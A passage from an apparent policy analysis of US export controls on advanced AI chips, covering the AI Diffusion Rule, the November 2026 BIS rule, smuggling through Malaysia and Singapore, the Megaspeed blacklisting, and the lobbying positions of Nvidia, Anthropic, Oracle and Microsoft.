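| Florida case | Four people faced charges | That 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia and Thailand |
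| Megaspeed | It bought chips on a very large scale; BIS considers it a diversion risk | That it sent chips to China |
| Chinese tenants | Chinese companies trained models on chips in the region | Whether some of this already broke US rules |

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that he had received no evidence of data centre tenants re-exporting chips illegally. He wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. This was fair, but a government with poor records of who imports chips would be unlikely to find much evidence itself.

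### The January 2025 rule and the permits that followed

Unlike Poland, Malaysia and Singapore do not seem to have campaigned publicly against the AI Diffusion Rule. Both depended heavily on American investors, and a loud complaint would have drawn attention to the shipments Washington was already asking about. The Indonesian and Thai governments' responses are harder to trace. Both countries had fewer AI data centres than Malaysia, so the cap was probably a less immediate problem for them.

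Singapore had the better case for promotion to the first tier. It is a close security partner of the United States, and chips billed there but shipped elsewhere would not have counted against its allocation, because BIS counted chips by destination. Malaysia would have lost more, because it faced both the cap on local buyers and the 7% limit on American cloud companies, which were behind some of the country's largest projects.

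Withdrawing the rule removed the caps but did not end US pressure over smuggling. In March 2025, two months before the withdrawal, Malaysia's then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the US wanted his government to monitor every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips into the country. In early July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule that would require licences for chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand.

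On 14 July, ten days after that report, Malaysia began requiring its own trade permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. The ministry used a catch-all power in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which let it control goods not yet on its list of strategic items. The timing suggests that it hoped to prevent the American rule.

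The permit gave Malaysian prosecutors a domestic offence to charge, which they had lacked. It did less to help officials find smugglers, because it applied when chips left the country, and a dishonest exporter would describe the servers as something else instead of seeking a permit. To catch such exporters, customs officers would need to know which chips had come in, who had bought them and whether they were still in place. More than a year later, in December 2026, Johari told parliament that his officials still lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

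Singapore relied more on the police and customs. Its investigation led to the fraud charges, and in June 2025 it helped BIS carry out an on-site check at Megaspeed that covered the goods, the documents and the use of the chips.

Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Super Micro case (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). If so, Washington was pressing Singapore to stop diversion while giving it little help with an important prosecution.

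### How Megaspeed changed American policy

BIS had known about Megaspeed for a long time. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments, summarised in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. That same month, BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for any large Megaspeed order in Singapore or Malaysia. In June, Nvidia added Megaspeed to its own list of forbidden customers. BIS interviewed Alice Huang around the same time but did not blacklist the company.

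On 8 November 2026, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He resigned on 12 November. Members of Congress used the scandal to ask why Commerce had not acted on Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China.

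BIS released the new rule on 16 November, eight days after the news broke. The Commerce Department described it as "written by and at the direction" of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments rarely say this about their own regulations, and it suggests that Commerce would not have issued the rule then if the decision had been its own. The licence requirement was already in the draft that Bloomberg reported in July 2025, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the content.

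Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump assured it that his return would not threaten national security. Within hours, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for American technology. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as a bar on buying US-made semiconductors.

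The listing covers three companies in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand. BIS will review any application to supply them with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cites only a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, and does not say that any diversion took place. BIS can list a company on this standard without proving a crime, so the listing does not establish whether the smuggling allegation is true.

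Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would stop the sales. BIS had left out a footnote that it often adds to such entries to make clear that they cover chips made abroad with American technology, as nearly all of Nvidia's are. BIS replied that its existing rules cover all advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The dispute matters little for deliveries to Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia, because the new rule already required a licence for those.

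### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with smuggling and renting separately and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

To curb smuggling, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule sets no quota. It exempts buyers that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, if BIS receives regular reports on the shipments. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, says these reports are monthly and list the equipment, its computing power, the quantities and everyone involved in the sale.

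BIS restricts renting through the licence requirement described above for the Gulf, which applies to data centres anywhere in the world and to customers based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s, which would fit in 95 eight-chip servers and draw just over one megawatt. Only about 150 to 230 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, or two to three racks, would reach the threshold, by the conversion used above for G42.

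The threshold is less than half of what any one second-tier company could have bought each year without a licence under the small-order exception of 2025. It is also far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If developers get 40% of that in practice, a model at the 10^26 scale that BIS used in January 2025 would take 760 of them

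10^26 ÷ (760 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 330 million seconds

or more than ten years. BIS was therefore aiming at much smaller projects too, and its text speaks of running advanced models as well as training them. A low threshold also makes it harder for a Chinese developer to spread one large job over many small contracts.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also guards against splitting by adding together data centres that are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, even if they are far apart. An operator with sites in Johor and Batam, the Indonesian island near Singapore, might have to count them as one or keep its Chinese customers on separate systems. Truly separate data centres can still serve the same Chinese company with up to 760 H100s each, so a customer with enough suppliers could rent a lot of computing power, though training one model across them would be slow and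 awkward.

The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre imports processors for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence when the use changes, even if it was not involved in the original export. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule itself took effect at once, although some early press reports treated the 90 days as a delay before all of it started.

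BIS left out computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. A Chinese-owned shopping or video service can therefore keep renting chips for that purpose. But it is hard for a data centre to check how a customer uses the chips, because the same ones can run a recommender system and later train a language model.

The legality of renting to Chinese companies before 19 November is now in dispute. Garekar describes it as legal, and most operators seem to have assumed so. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. An operator applying for a licence to continue has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, which could be uncomfortable if BIS decides that the operator should have asked for permission years ago.

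BIS also warned governments that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. In January 2025, BIS had offered better terms to countries that improved their controls, but the rule's summary contains no such offer.

### How the five governments responded

Singapore's ministries said within hours that they were studying the measure and talking to the companies affected. "Singapore is a trusted international business hub", a spokesperson said in the statement, quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Wong said the next day that the loss of trade passing through Singapore would be manageable, but he was more concerned about the chips that companies used there. He offered to help American officials with checks and promised "clear and firm"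 action against businesses that used Singapore to get round the controls.

Singapore's government wanted what it called trusted access for legitimate companies. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, discussed this with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. She also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were expanding in Singapore. Those companies do not need Singapore's help to get chips, since they have American headquarters or parents. Local firms are the ones at risk, and an arrangement for them would resemble the approvals BIS gave to named companies in the UAE.

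Malaysia's position took longer to settle. On 18 November Johari said that data centres should comply, that chips were strategic assets and that the rule would give investors "clear direction". He also said he was unsure how it would affect individual companies' financing and would ask Washington about licences and services to third parties. The Malaysian press published calls for more guidance, including The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). A day later a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with customs' help, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

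By 1 December Johari was more impatient. He asked in parliament how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who was buying the chips, and said he had proposed that they provide a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia was already investigating Megaspeed's local unit, and it told data centre operators not to host, lease capacity to or do business with any of the seven blacklisted companies.

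The request for a list was reasonable because Nvidia knows its direct customers, Commerce had obtained Nvidia's records on at least one of them, and licence applications will now give BIS the names of many more. Malaysia could also collect the names by making importers register, much as it already makes exporters apply for permits. An American list would be quicker, but it would miss chips bought second-hand or through dealers.

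Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had told Trump this at the regional summit in Manila.

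He said that American companies could export the chips they made in Malaysia only to the United States, but BIS's summary of the rule contains no such condition. The rule covers chips going into Malaysia and who uses them there. He may have been thinking of wider trade talks, since he also mentioned existing agreements. His promise protected Chinese factories making their own chips in Malaysia, but not Chinese companies renting Nvidia's chips there, so Malaysia could keep it and still comply with the rule in full.

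Brazil's inclusion on the list was a surprise. The government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz notes that BIS neither named a Brazilian company nor gave evidence of any diversion in Brazil. He sees two plans at risk. One is a public supercomputer, budgeted at about one billion reais, which may need thousands of advanced processors. The other is Redata, a data-centre incentive programme whose Brazilian beneficiaries would need American permission for chips that an American competitor could import freely.

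The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for Brazil's inclusion is a data centre being built at Pecém, a port in the north-east, for TikTok, the video service founded by China's ByteDance. This is plausible but odd, because the rule exempts recommender systems, which are TikTok's main use for such chips. BIS may have doubted that the site would run only recommender systems. The exemption also applies only to the remote-access control, so a Brazilian owner would still need a licence to import the chips.

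The positions of the Indonesian and Thai governments are again less clear than those of the other three. Thailand at least has a direct interest in the investigation, because Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary is on the blacklist.

### A Malaysian-owned data centre under both rules

Under each rule, a Malaysian company's options for filling a data centre in Johor with Nvidia chips depend on the company's size and its customers.

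| Plan | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in a year (1.4 MW) | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| 10,000 H100s (14 MW) | Licence; approval presumed while Malaysia's allocation lasted | Licence, decided case by case |
| 100,000 H100s (140 MW) | In practice only as a national validated end user | Licence, decided case by case; no fixed ceiling |
| Renting more than 760 H100s to Chinese companies | No general licence requirement, though BIS could examine an approved operator's customers | Licence |
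| An American competitor next door | At most 7% of its AI computing power in Malaysia | No licence if it meets the reporting terms |

The small operator is worse off because the exception for small orders disappeared with the rest of the January 2025 rule. The company that wants 10,000 chips would have needed a licence either way. Under that rule, its order would have taken a fifth of Malaysia's allocation, which might have been used up before the company applied. Now there is no allocation, but BIS does not promise to approve the licence.

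Only the largest Malaysian buyer might gain. Under the January rule, it would have needed special status to install 100,000 chips, and perhaps an agreement between the two governments. Now it can apply without either. But BIS has just called Malaysia risky, and is likely to examine an application for that many chips very closely.

The biggest change is to competition with American companies. The January rule limited how much Amazon, Google or Microsoft could build in Malaysia, which would have left some of the market to local firms with licences. The November rule removes that limit and puts the burden on the local firms. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore for the same reason. A Malaysian company can presumably avoid the burden by leasing its building to an American company, which would import the chips itself. The Malaysian company would then earn rent, while the American company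 made the money from AI services.

The November rule is clearly worse for a data centre built around Chinese tenants. Such a data centre could lose its main customers by February 2027 and might not easily replace them, because American cloud companies can offer everyone else the same chips without a licence.

A Malaysian owner is therefore probably worse off under the November rule than under the caps, unless it is very large and has no important Chinese customers. Owners of any size are worse off than they were between May 2025 and November 2026, when they needed no licence.

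Much depends on how quickly BIS decides, and the delays Just Security found in approvals for India are not encouraging. A six-month delay is expensive when the building is finished and the chips are losing value. A bank lending to a Johor developer in 2025 could have checked BIS's public dashboard to see how much of Malaysia's allocation was left, but no such figure is available now.

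## Nvidia and the chip industry

The second-tier governments were mostly arguing over access to Nvidia's products. The California company held over 80% of the GPU market, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). Nvidia wanted the sales as much as these countries did, and it attacked the rule more harshly than their governments did.

### What Nvidia had at stake

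Nvidia's revenue more than doubled to $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025). About 53% of that, or $69 billion, came from outside the United States, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the report. *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025) cites Reuters figures that put China's share of revenue at about 17%. If that share held for the whole year, roughly $47 billion came from all other foreign countries.

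These figures do not show how much Nvidia sold to the second tier. The $47 billion includes sales to Taiwan, Japan, Germany and the other first-tier partners. Sales are also recorded by billing location, so Singapore looked like a huge market even though most of the chips billed there went elsewhere. Chips that an American cloud company bought at home and installed in India would likewise count as US sales.

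The caps are easier to price. At the €30,000 per chip used above for Poland, a country's three-year allocation was worth €1.5 billion, or a little over 1% of Nvidia's revenue for a single year. Most second-tier countries would never have bought that much, so the cap on them would have cost Nvidia little. It stood to lose much more in the few countries planning gigawatt data centres. Filling Reliance's site at Jamnagar in India with H100s would have cost

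714,000 × €30,000 ≈ €21 billion

although approved status would have let Reliance buy nearly half of those chips by the end of 2027.

Some supporters of the rule said it affected few countries, because most AI data centres were in the United States and the first tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects this argument. The argument fairly described Nvidia's existing customers but left out the new ones the company hoped to win.

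Even those losses might have taken years to appear. Demand for AI processors exceeded supply, so Nvidia could probably have sold in Texas any chips it was not allowed to sell in Johor. That may be why Nvidia listed the affected products in its January filing on the rule but, as TrendForce noted, did not warn of any material financial impact.

Nvidia's annual report in February listed many more possible harms. The company wrote that the rule would shrink the market for American chips, encourage customers to invest in foreign alternatives, add compliance costs and expose American companies to retaliation. Nvidia also said it might have to move some operations out of the affected countries, which would be serious because it had about 4,700 employees in and around Israel. Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the list is weak evidence of what Nvidia expected.

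### Did the rule cover gaming hardware?

On 13 January 2025, the day the rule was released, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach" in a statement. He also complained that officials had drafted it in secret. But Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told reporters that her department had taken pains to consult industry, according to Export Compliance Daily.

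Finkle's most specific claim was that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech* reports that Raimondo said the government had been "crystal clear" that the rule did not apply to gaming chips. Nvidia's published speeds help settle the dispute.

| Nvidia product | Main use | TPP | Limit for a second-tier buyer without a licence |
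|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Training and running large AI models | 15,832 | About 1,700 a year |
| L40S | AI and graphics in data centres | about 5,860 | About 4,600 a year |
| L4 | Video and smaller AI tasks in data centres | about 1,940 | About 13,900 a year |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | about 5,290 | None |

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card in 2024, was above the 4,800 TPP threshold, so the worldwide licence requirement technically covered it. But BIS exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, except for buyers in or from the third tier. A shop in Warsaw could therefore have imported the card without limit. Nvidia's investor filings are consistent with what Raimondo said. The list of affected products in its annual report includes no gaming cards, and Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* notes that the January list also left out the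 new Blackwell gaming cards.

Finkle, though, wrote only that the rule would control "technology" found in gaming PCs, and the L40S and the RTX 4090 use the same underlying chip. BIS restricted the L40S and exempted the RTX 4090 because of how Nvidia designed and marketed them. That distinction gives some support to Finkle's complaint that the government would have a say in how companies design and market their products, but BIS had used the same test since 2023.

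His argument was stronger for mainstream computing in general. The L4 has about an eighth of an H100's computing power, and nobody would choose it to train a leading AI model. But exporting it in large quantities still required a licence, because BIS set a lower threshold for small, dense chips. Nvidia also listed a workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, among the affected products.

The limits would also have complicated second-hand sales. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the small-order exception covered shipments into a country but not transfers within it. A Polish company would therefore apparently have needed a licence to sell a few old A100s to another firm in Poland. Nvidia warned investors that the restrictions would apply even to products sold years earlier.

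Finkle was misleading about gaming PCs but right that BIS had written rules for ordinary hardware that had little to do with the most advanced AI.

### Did it add nothing to security?

Finkle also wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would make it harder for competitors to get round the controls through smuggling and remote access, according to IndustryWeek's *US Announces New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports*.

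On smuggling, Sullivan was right. Before the rule, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could order thousands of chips without telling Washington who would use them. The rule would have required a licence for any large order, including Megaspeed's. Even small orders would have left some record. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a seller using the small-order exception had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more:

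3,200,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 200 H100s

BIS did not have to approve the shipment, and a smuggler could have stayed below that figure or used several front companies. The rule would still have helped somewhat, though it would have caught careless smugglers more easily than patient ones.

Nvidia could have made the stronger argument that the caps added little to the licences, because a licence requirement lets officials check a buyer whether or not the buyer's country has a quota. The November 2026 rule for Malaysia and its neighbours works this way. But to make that argument, Nvidia would have had to accept worldwide licensing, which it also opposed.

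### Did it rig the market?

Finkle accused the administration of "attempting to rig market outcomes" but did not say who would win. In its annual report, Nvidia said it feared that companies with universal validated end user status would favour their own processors over Nvidia's. The large American cloud companies were the obvious candidates for that status, and Nvidia lists Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in the report among its competitors in AI chips.

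The rule did not directly favour the cloud companies' own chips. Covington notes that BIS would have counted all of a company's advanced chips towards the geographic limits, so a Google processor would have counted as much as an Nvidia one of equal power. But the rule could have hurt Nvidia indirectly. If a few large cloud companies had built most of the second tier's data centres, Nvidia would have lost independent customers in Malaysia or India that did not design their own chips, and would have depended more on buyers that did.

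Finkle did not mention that the rule also protected established chip designers. To sell the most powerful data-centre chips to first-tier buyers under the licence exemption, a company had to be on BIS's list of approved designers, mostly Western multinationals, or qualify for a temporary status open until April 2026. A newcomer would have had to apply.

The word "rig" implies that officials set out to pick commercial winners, and the only evidence of that is their open preference for American and allied operators. But the limits did affect competition, and this was the best of Finkle's three main objections, though Nvidia's large market share made it a slightly awkward one for the company to raise.

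### From Finkle's statement to May 2025

A week before the inauguration, Nvidia's Finkle credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American strength in AI, and looked forward to a return to its policies. Goldman called the statement unusually blunt. Nvidia had traditionally left political arguments to trade associations. A month earlier, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to criticise Biden's new controls on chipmaking equipment and said that interactions with the administration had been "great".

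Nvidia had also spent very little on lobbying. Goldman, citing lobbying disclosures compiled by OpenSecrets, gives $90,000 for 2022 and $500,000 for 2023, when Nvidia's revenue was about $500,000 every four minutes. These totals exclude most of its lobbying through trade associations. They also end before the campaign against the rule, so they provide a baseline but little information about what Nvidia spent on that campaign.

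Dangor, citing the New York Times, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before its release.

In the spring, Huang himself told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that if the rule took effect on 15 May without significant changes, Nvidia would be "forced to similarly retreat from the rest of the world", as it had from China. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*, quotes the remark alongside Huang's warning that Huawei was already moving into the markets Nvidia would leave.

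This was a great exaggeration. Eighteen foreign partners would have kept almost unrestricted access, and every second-tier country could still have bought tens of thousands of chips. But Nvidia would have needed Washington's approval to supply the largest foreign projects.

On 30 April, Huang spoke about American manufacturing at the Hill and Valley Forum, a technology conference in Washington, according to Newsio's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling 'tall tales'* (2025). CNBC's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling 'tall tales'* (2025) reports that he also spoke that day at a White House event on investing in America, with President Trump beside him. That spring, Nvidia announced plans to build AI supercomputers in the United States. Like the Gulf governments, it had found something to offer the new president, but no public evidence shows that anyone promised to drop the rule in return.

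The White House gave Nvidia only some of what it wanted. In April the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls.

### AMD and the Semiconductor Industry Association

AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival in AI processors, seems to have taken no public position of its own on the caps. Because BIS counted computing power, AMD's chips would have used up as much of a second-tier country's allocation as equally powerful Nvidia chips. But AMD sold far fewer AI chips, so it had less to lose and could leave the argument to others.

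The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which both companies belong, opposed the rule from the start. Its president, John Neuffer, said in January that the rule would hand strategic markets to competitors. In April the SIA sent BIS an 11-page submission detailing its objections, summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the controls, which BIS had presented as aimed at the gravest risks, would affect "a vast array of mainstream computing projects", including some using less advanced chips. Finkle had made a similar argument, which also mentioned gaming PCs.

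It also asked why BIS had created three tiers when exporters already worked with established country groups. Exporters would have to learn a new list, and the choice of list mattered a great deal to the countries concerned. Country Group A:5, the existing group of favoured trading partners, already included Poland, Switzerland and India. Using it as the first tier would have avoided several of the protests. But the group did not include Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, and it would have given India the unlimited access that BIS apparently wanted to prevent. BIS therefore had a reason to draw up a new list, but it never explained the one it chose.

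### Anthropic defends the tiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disagreed with Nvidia and strongly supported the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, asked the administration to strengthen the rule in three ways.

- **Tiers:** Second-tier countries with secure data centres should be able to get more chips, or move up a tier, through agreements with Washington. A country with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign one before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies.
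- **Small orders:** BIS should lower the limit of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $40 million, because smugglers could place several orders just below it. Anthropic did not propose a new figure.
- **Enforcement:** BIS should get more money and staff.

The first proposal would have given Poland the route to promotion that the rule lacked.

Anthropic thought even a short delay to the rule would be dangerous because it expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027. It argued that computing power was China's main bottleneck, and that Chinese companies were using front companies in third countries to get around it. It also feared that AI data centres would move abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. It wrote that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build on the necessary scale both in the United States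 and overseas.

Much of Anthropic's evidence concerned China, which other controls already covered. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train leading Chinese models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold for American models. This supports enforcing the controls on China, but it does not show that a country such as Portugal needed a cap. The argument about data centres moving abroad supports the caps more directly, because they would have kept more chips in the United States regardless of smuggling.

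Nvidia and Anthropic argued publicly about smuggling. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" and said that such large, heavy and sensitive electronics could not be transported that way. According to Nolan, Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI, and said that China had half of the world's AI researchers. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any single company's interest.

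The stories had sources, but they were poor examples. The footnotes in Anthropic's submission show that the woman with the false bump was carrying Intel processors for ordinary computers. The lobster case did involve Nvidia GPUs. Another example, 53,000 chips worth $12 million sent through South Korea, works out at

$12,000,000 ÷ 53,000 ≈ $226

per chip, far too cheap for AI processors. Anthropic also wrote that Singapore's prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. The charges concerned lies to suppliers, and officials did not know at the time where the servers had ended up.

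Nvidia was therefore right to question the anecdotes. If it also meant that smuggling was a minor problem, it was wrong. The Florida charges six months later involved Nvidia processors.

Each company's position suited its business. Nvidia earns more when more customers compete for its chips. Anthropic buys computing power, so if fewer chips went abroad, more would be left for American AI developers, perhaps at lower prices. Benzinga's *Nvidia Slams Amazon-Backed Anthropic Over Support For Stricter China Chip Bans* (2025) notes that Anthropic's investors include Amazon and Alphabet. Both companies design chips that compete with Nvidia's and run cloud businesses that could have sought universal validated end user status. Anthropic did back export controls on some model weights, which would have applied to companies like itself, but these would have affected it little because it sells access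 to its models and keeps the weights private.

Anthropic and Nvidia both had a stake in the rule, so their claims need checking. The two companies' claims hold up about equally well. Anthropic made a good case for licences and better enforcement, and Nvidia and the SIA made a good case that BIS had covered too much hardware. Neither side showed whether a cap of 50,000 chips per country was right.

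### What Nvidia gained and what it still faced

Nvidia welcomed the administration's decision in May 2025 to drop the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules* notes that the company could keep shipping to Europe without restrictions. Nvidia could also keep selling to India, Israel and most of Southeast Asia without licences. It announced projects with Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the UAE, though these still needed licences under the 2023 controls.

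BIS had never enforced the caps, so their withdrawal spared Nvidia only future losses. The restrictions on China had already cost Nvidia and AMD billions of dollars combined, as both wrote down the value of chips they could no longer sell there.

Washington later relaxed its position on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory), AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, subject to security requirements, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). A year earlier, BIS would have refused such applications by default. Since November 2026 it has also decided applications from Malaysian buyers case by case, so on paper Malaysia and China now face a similar standard for these chips.

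Worldwide licensing also remained under consideration. 3DTested's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* describes a draft system based on the size of each order. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would go through a simplified review, while the largest clusters would require both investment in the United States and an agreement between governments. By the conversion used above for G42, 1,000 GB300s equal 3,300 to 5,000 H100s. That is two to three times the small-order limit of the AI Diffusion Rule, but orders under that limit had required no review. According to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the department denied that it was bringing back the old rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

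BIS did issue a rule in November 2026, when Nvidia was in the middle of the Megaspeed scandal and Huang had briefly resigned. Nvidia now faces licence requirements for many of its customers in the five countries that BIS named, and limits on renting its chips to Chinese companies. In February 2025 it had warned investors about a market that favoured a few large cloud companies with their own processors. The exemption for American-owned buyers now gives those companies an advantage over local ones in the five countries, without the 7% limit that the AI Diffusion Rule would have placed on them.

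## Oracle, Microsoft and the other cloud providers

Cloud companies buy AI chips, install them in data centres around the world and rent out the computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the largest American providers easier access to second-tier countries than anyone else, but Oracle and Microsoft both campaigned against it. Oracle asked the Trump administration to scrap the rule and start again, while Microsoft asked it to remove the caps and keep most of the rest.

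### Repeal or revision

Oracle argued against the limits in three blog posts by Ken Glueck. In December 2024 he attacked the leaked draft, especially its country quotas and its list of favoured countries. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, published on 5 January, Glueck (2025) focused on the burden on cloud companies, which faced new security audits and uncertainty about data centres they had already built. In *America Last?*, published on 4 February, three weeks after BIS released the rule, Glueck (2025) asked the new administration to withdraw it entirely. He wanted BIS to issue a proposed rule instead and consult the industry, which he said it had failed to do. He wrote that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days.

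Glueck did accept some export controls. He wanted to keep large quantities of the newest chips out of China, and in January he suggested regulating specific dangers, such as the use of AI to design weapons of mass destruction. He also accepted rules for data centres big enough to train the most advanced models, which he said held hundreds of thousands of GPUs. But far fewer chips could reach the 10^26 operations at which BIS began to control models. On the assumptions used above for Southeast Asia, 50,000 H100s would take

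10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds

or about two months. A rule that covered only the sites Glueck described would have missed some that BIS wanted to control, although leading developers were already planning much larger ones.

Microsoft began more cautiously. In January it said it was "confident" that it could "comply fully" with the rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*. Its main public objection was *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a 27 February post by its president, Brad Smith. He asked the administration to abolish the second tier and the caps but keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers used AI. Like Anthropic, he also wanted the Commerce Department to have the resources to enforce the rule.

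Nvidia had objected on the day the rule was released, according to Nover's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far?* By the time Smith wrote, the administration was reportedly considering changes, according to GeekWire, which may explain why he was so specific about what to keep. An official rewriting the rule would have found Smith's posts more useful than Glueck's, which gave reasons to repeal it.

### How the shares worked

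BIS limited the share of its AI computing power that each universal validated end user could place in different parts of the world, but not its total computing power. To calculate the shares, a company had to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the advanced AI chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

The table shows how this would have affected two American companies, one with computing power equal to 1 million H100s and one with the equivalent of 200,000.

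| Location | Share of the company's total | Company with 1,000,000 H100s | Company with 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| All second-tier countries together | At most 25% | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Any one second-tier country | At most 7% | 70,000 | 14,000 |

The remaining chips could go to first-tier countries abroad. The larger company could put 250,000 H100s in countries such as Germany and Japan if it used its full quarter in the second tier, or 500,000 if it stayed out of that tier. In February Glueck described the first-tier countries as fighting over the smaller figure, but BIS did not require anyone to fill the second-tier share. Companies based in first-tier countries could also buy their own chips without a licence.

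The limits rose as a company grew. Suppose the larger company had reached 7% in India and wanted another 1,000 H100s there. Its total would have to grow by

1,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14,300

so it would need to install about 13,300 elsewhere.

Glueck found this absurd, arguing that a given number of chips in a country is either a problem or not, regardless of how many the company owns in the United States. This is a good objection if the aim is to prevent smuggling, since 70,000 chips in one country don't become as safe as 14,000 just because their owner has more chips at home. But BIS also wanted to keep most of the computing power for advanced AI in the United States and allied countries, and limiting each company's foreign share serves that aim fairly directly.

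The shares also had an advantage over the country allocations, because they did not become stricter as chips improved. A company that replaced all its H100s with newer chips would have kept the same percentages. Glueck's December warning that better chips would soon exceed the caps was true of the country allocations but not of the shares in the final rule.

### Did the limits leave room for only three and a half countries?

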